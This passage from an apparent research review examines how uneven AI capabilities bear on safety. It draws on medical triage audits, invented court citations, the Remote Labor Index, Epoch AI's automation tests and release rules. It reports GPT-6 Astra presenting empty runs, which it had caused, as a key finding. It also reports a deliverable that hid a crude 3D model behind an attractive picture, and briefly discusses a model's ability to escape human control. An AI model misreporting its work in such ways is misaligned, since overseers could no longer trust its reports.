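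The models' weak spots also differed, and depended on the wording. On a newly written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the letter for emergency care in only 4 of 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 25 right in both formats. On the audit's original asthma case without test results, GPT-5.2 was right on all 16 variations and Claude Opus 4.6 on only 7. Either case alone would mislead a reader about which model to trust with asthma.

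*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* covers slightly newer models, with 150 responses each to patients' questions about breathing problems:

| Model | Acceptable advice on urgency | Not urgent enough, high-risk questions | Not urgent enough, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.7% | 8% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | 16% | 6% |
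| Grok 4.1 | 75.3% | 22% | 9% |

All three models did worse on the high-risk questions. Part of this gap is built into the comparison, because advice can't be too relaxed when staying at home is the right answer. The models with higher overall accuracy also made fewer dangerous errors. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but if this pattern held generally, a hospital could choose the safest model by its average score, and an index of scatter would add nothing.

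*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* tested a model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. Reducing the randomness in the model's answers made them more repeatable, but the model still underrated serious warning signs, which suggests that dangerous errors aren't just random variation between runs.

These results don't establish a trend. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access ChatGPT Health, so they compared a health product with general models rather than an old version with a new one. Mount Sinai says its researchers plan to test updated versions. All the models in these audits are older than GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

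### Comparing models with different profiles

Trials can follow an error from the model to a professional's decision. Laboratory studies, with their film questions and simulated assistants, couldn't have shown that trained doctors would accept wrong diagnoses, or that a chatbot's knowledge would mostly fail to reach the patient. But most of the trials used written cases, and few measured health outcomes. The main outcomes of *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in working hospitals, were consultation length, coordination of care and ease of communication. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four eligible studies, and none of the tools in them used machine learning. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* reports that evidence on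 whether people follow a chatbot's advice rests largely on what they say they would do.

Hardly any trials compare models, which is the biggest gap in the evidence on unevenness. Bean and colleagues came closest, though largely incidentally. On its own, Llama 3 was the best of their three models at naming conditions and the worst at choosing the level of care, a difference of 50 percentage points between the two tasks. GPT-4o's difference was 30 points. Yet neither the people who used Llama 3 nor those who used GPT-4o were significantly worse than the control group at choosing the level of care. This is slight evidence against a large effect of unevenness, but with two tasks, three models and so much lost in communication between people and models, even a substantial effect could have gone unnoticed.

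A trial would have to be large because emergencies are rare. If one model underrated 8% of emergencies and another 16%, as ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did with high-risk breathing questions, a trial would need about 255 emergencies per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 2% of users had an emergency, that would take about 12,750 people per model, or 25,500 in total, nearly twice as many as in the Fitbit trial. The trial would also compare only two models, which would differ in much more than their scatter.

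## Records of deployed systems and rules for release

People routinely give AI systems real work outside trials, and some of the failures leave a public record. These records include many cases of misplaced trust, but they don't show whether uneven models cause more of them. Developers and regulators therefore have to set rules for release without knowing whether unevenness adds to the problem. Current rules mostly concern single dangerous abilities rather than the whole capability profile.

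### Invented citations in court

In 2023, two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research an injury claim against the airline Avianca, and their filing cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the other side and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000.

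The case is an early entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a worldwide database kept by a law lecturer in Paris. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives the database's total at the end of December as 712 cases. By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455, so it doubled in less than five months. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), from a legal technology company, counts the American cases in the database that involve a lawyer. There were 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, and the daily rate in 2026 was more than twice that of 2025. By 10 October the database had 1,492 American entries, and Vaquill found that 587 of them (39%) involved a lawyer. Many of the others concern people who represented themselves.

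The person who filed the document was usually the first to be misled. Charlotin mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so judges caught the inventions in these cases almost by definition, and a false citation that nobody noticed would not appear.

Invented citations are a surprising failure because competent legal writing is normally a sign that the citations are real. A person who can write a competent legal argument knows whether they looked a case up or imagined it. Specialist tools have the same weakness. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a 2025 article found that legal research systems hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time even though they retrieved documents before answering. But the court records alone don't show that people were misled because the model was better at other things.

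### Olympiad medals and clock faces

VentureBeat reports a starker contrast from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual report on the field. Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of the six problems within the 4.5-hour limit. On ClockBench, which has 720 questions about 180 clock designs, it scored 50.1%, compared with about 90% for people. Few ordinary adults could solve even one olympiad problem, so the model is far better than them at olympiad mathematics but much worse at reading clocks. When researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images, the models improved only on familiar designs.

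Other contrasts in the Index are harder to interpret. Agents now solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while leading models score between 62.9% and 70.2% on τ-bench, where they have to talk to a customer and use software tools. Without human scores on both, the gap may mean only that τ-bench is harder.

The Index also counts documented AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. These totals don't separate surprising failures from other harms, such as deliberate misuse.

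### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test rather than a record of use, but the test is closer to paid work than most benchmarks are. It contains 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the original brief and files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects for which at least two of the three think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's.

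| Published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise, because the test conditions also changed. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original limit as $30 per project, while in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours, and a second agent that criticized its drafts.

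Mazeika and colleagues describe which types of project succeeded in 2025 but give no success rate for each. Agents did well at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports, collecting data from websites and coding interactive charts. They often failed at architecture, games and web development, where they had to look at their own work or try it out to find the mistakes. The researchers do give figures for what was wrong with the work:

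| Fault | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some deliverables had several faults. A client would notice a corrupted file at once, but might not notice that a house's design changes from one drawing to the next.

A breakdown by category would have meant little in 2025, when the best agent completed about six projects. Fable 5.2's score corresponds to nearly a hundred completed projects, but the average category has only about ten projects in total. If a model completes four out of ten, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 12% to 74%, so only very large differences between categories would be clear.

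In the July results, the time a project takes a person was a poor guide to whether AI could do it. Success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer. Models still couldn't transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, both quick for a skilled person, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. A long job may be easy but tedious, so time isn't the same as difficulty. Still, a client who tried an agent on a short job before trusting it with a long one would learn less than they might expect.

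Some failures also looked like successes. When a brief asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human evaluators, but it had trouble judging newer models. It estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8's at 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. The Center's explanation is that the judge has to operate professional software to check a deliverable, which is one of the things AI agents do worst.

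### Why the records don't connect unevenness to harm

The daily rate of cases slightly more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but nobody knows how many court filings people prepare with AI. The failure rate per filing fell if that number tripled over the same period, but rose if it grew by half. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more suspicious, so they probably catch more failures.

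Suppose an even model and an uneven one each have 100 reported failures, but people use the even model five times as often. Suppose also that users report a larger share of the uneven model's failures because they are strange enough to be worth talking about:

| | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| Reported failures | 100 | 100 |
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Reported failures per 10,000 uses | 1 | 5 |
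| Share of failures that users report | 10% | 50% |
| Actual failures per 10,000 uses | 10 | 10 |

The models fail equally often. They look equally safe on raw counts, but dividing by use makes the uneven one look five times worse. For real systems, both the number of uses and the share of failures reported are usually unknown.

Users also choose what to ask, so a model known to be bad at tax law may cause fewer tax errors than one that is fairly good at it. Some kinds of failure are also more likely to become public. An invented citation is easy to prove because anyone can look up the case, and a judge writes a decision about it, but a subtly misleading summary of a real case leaves no such record.

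Finally, the records rarely identify the model well enough to match it to a profile. Of five early entries in Charlotin's database, from April to June 2023, three don't name the tool and two list it only as "ChatGPT". A company could do much better with its own logs if it recorded the model version, the type of task, whether the user expected the model to succeed, and the outcome of a random sample of uses, including those nobody complained about. With logs from enough models, researchers could test whether adding scatter improves predictions of surprising failures.

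### Three hypotheses that disagree

Morris and colleagues suggest several ways unevenness might affect the safety of advanced models. One is the "Golem Problem", named after the clay servant of Jewish legend. A model with superhuman coding or scientific skill but a poor grasp of context might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences, which could cause accidents or make misuse easier.

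However, they also suggest that an uneven model may be less able to escape human control, because the people covering its gaps could notice an attempt and stop it.

They also argue that a rise in a model's minimum ability could be an early warning. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes reasoning, technical skill and specialist knowledge, so a model that is at least competent at everything can make more use of dangerous specialist skills.

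These ideas can give opposite verdicts on the same change. Suppose a new version of a model keeps its coding skill and greatly improves its judgment:

| Version | Coding | Judgment | Level | Jaggedness index | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1 |
| New | +3 | +2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | +2 |

The new version is safer if the main danger is the Golem Problem, but worse if the danger is a model that can act without people, in which case the rise in its lowest score is a warning. Both could be true, because accidents and loss of control are different harms. A change in the jaggedness index therefore can't be judged good or bad until someone specifies the harm.

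The three arguments also depend on which abilities are strong or weak, not on how much the scores scatter. In the Golem Problem, swapping the old version's two scores would leave the scatter unchanged but give the opposite of a Golem. A model depends on people if it lacks an ability that a particular plan requires. The minimum matters only if it covers relevant abilities, since a model that can't read a clock might still be able to help design a pathogen.

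Morris and colleagues offer these as hypotheses to test. The rising minimum would be the easiest to check. Researchers could use past models to test whether a model's lowest score predicts its successor's dangerous abilities better than the model's average score does.

The policy hypotheses need similar tests. Morris and colleagues expect uneven systems to complement workers, who can cover the gaps. They expect more even systems to have little effect on jobs until they become cheap and good enough to replace people quickly. They also want governments to track which abilities are growing fastest, because a sudden jump in finding software flaws could endanger banks or power grids before anyone had prepared. That is a sensible use of a profile, but it requires only the trend in one ability, not an index of the whole profile.

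### What current rules measure

Developers' safety frameworks set out which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if a model has them. According to Morris and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI focus on capability spikes in areas such as cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. System cards, which report a model's safety tests, cover similar areas. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a guide to Anthropic's latest card, has separate headings for biological threats, autonomy, cyber, agent safety and influence campaigns.

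A threshold limits a model's score on one ability, whereas the jaggedness index measures how much its scores differ across abilities. Suppose the limit for biology is +2. A model that scores +2.5 on biology, coding and writing exceeds the limit but has an index of 0. A model that scores +1, +3 and −1 stays below the limit but has an index of 1.63. A regulator who used the index would worry about the second model, although only the first exceeds the limit. Separate thresholds can also miss a dangerous model, because it could stay just under each one and still be dangerous when it combines the abilities. Testing it on a whole task that requires all of them would address this more directly than measuring how unequal they are.

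How a developer releases a model can also matter more than the model's capability profile. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos. Profiling the underlying model would give the same result for both products, although their risks differ. Morris and colleagues accept that the unevenness of the deployed system may be more relevant in practice than that of the model.

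Government documents give some attention to unevenness but don't set a test for it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, alludes to models' uneven abilities and calls for broader evaluations, as Morris and colleagues note. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, whatever its strengths and weaknesses. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, come closer to such a test. Once those duties apply, providers will have to state how accurate a system is for its intended purpose, describe foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and help the people overseeing it stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. A provider could do all this without measuring how performance varies across other tasks.

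### Approving tasks instead of models

An organisation can accept a model for some tasks and reject it for others. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work from their employer, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research, using the standards that apply to staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and their work on every task kept in the test would have needed revision or rejection. But Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

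The 65% average would not have helped with that decision, and it would have hidden a more worrying failure. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a key finding about those models' abilities. In November, Hong (2026) tested six models for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capability.

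Before approving a task, an evaluator should test the weakest ability the task depends on. But the lowest of several scores is usually low partly through bad luck. If a model is equally good at ten things and each score has a standard error of 0.4, the lowest score will be about 0.6 below the true value on average. The evaluator should therefore retest the apparent weak spot with new questions before rejecting the model or assigning someone to cover for the weakness.

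Giving a person the steps an AI is known to do badly can work well, and checking often takes much less time than doing the job. Human evaluators for the Remote Labor Index took 11.4 minutes on average to judge a deliverable. If an agent has a 41.3% chance of completing a job that takes a professional 11.5 hours, and the professional starts again whenever it fails, the expected human time, including the check, falls to about 6.9 hours. This estimate is optimistic because the evaluators could compare the work with a professional's finished version, which a real client would not have. A quick check could miss a problem like the fake bathroom picture.

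Courts have adopted a similar remedy for invented citations. UNC Law Library mentions a change to one US state's rules that requires people submitting filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The requirement applies whichever model was used, and nobody needs to know that model's capability profile.

### Publishing profiles

Launch announcements already contain something like a capability profile, but the developer chooses its contents. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counts 15 lines of scores in Anthropic's comparison, with one of its two new models ahead on 13. Several lines have no score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. On a coding test, Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, and Fable scored lower at maximum effort than at the next setting down. A useful profile would include the model's weak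 areas, the settings used and a human baseline for each test.

Outside evaluators can fill some of the gaps. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, splits Epoch AI's capability index by subject:

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Someone choosing a programming assistant would pick differently depending on which column they saw, though the differences are small. But evaluators depend on what developers disclose, and Stanford's AI Index reports that disclosure is getting worse. The average score on a transparency index of major developers fell 17 points to 40 out of 100.

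Morris and colleagues would like profiles to appear in system cards and tutorials. A model could also warn users when a request falls in a weak area, or suggest another model. They acknowledge that this might confuse people rather than help them. A user who sees ten scores may not know which ones apply to their task, or may assume that a high score for "reasoning" means the model is good at legal research. The descriptions of AI behaviour that helped people in the earlier labelling experiment were much more specific than such scores.

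Even a clear warning may not stop users from accepting a model's errors. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept filing invented citations despite court orders, formal ethics opinions, training courses and published evidence that legal research tools make mistakes. Before making profiles compulsory, a regulator could randomly assign users to see a full profile, a one-line warning about the task in front of them, or only the model's average score, and count how many of the model's errors each group accepts.
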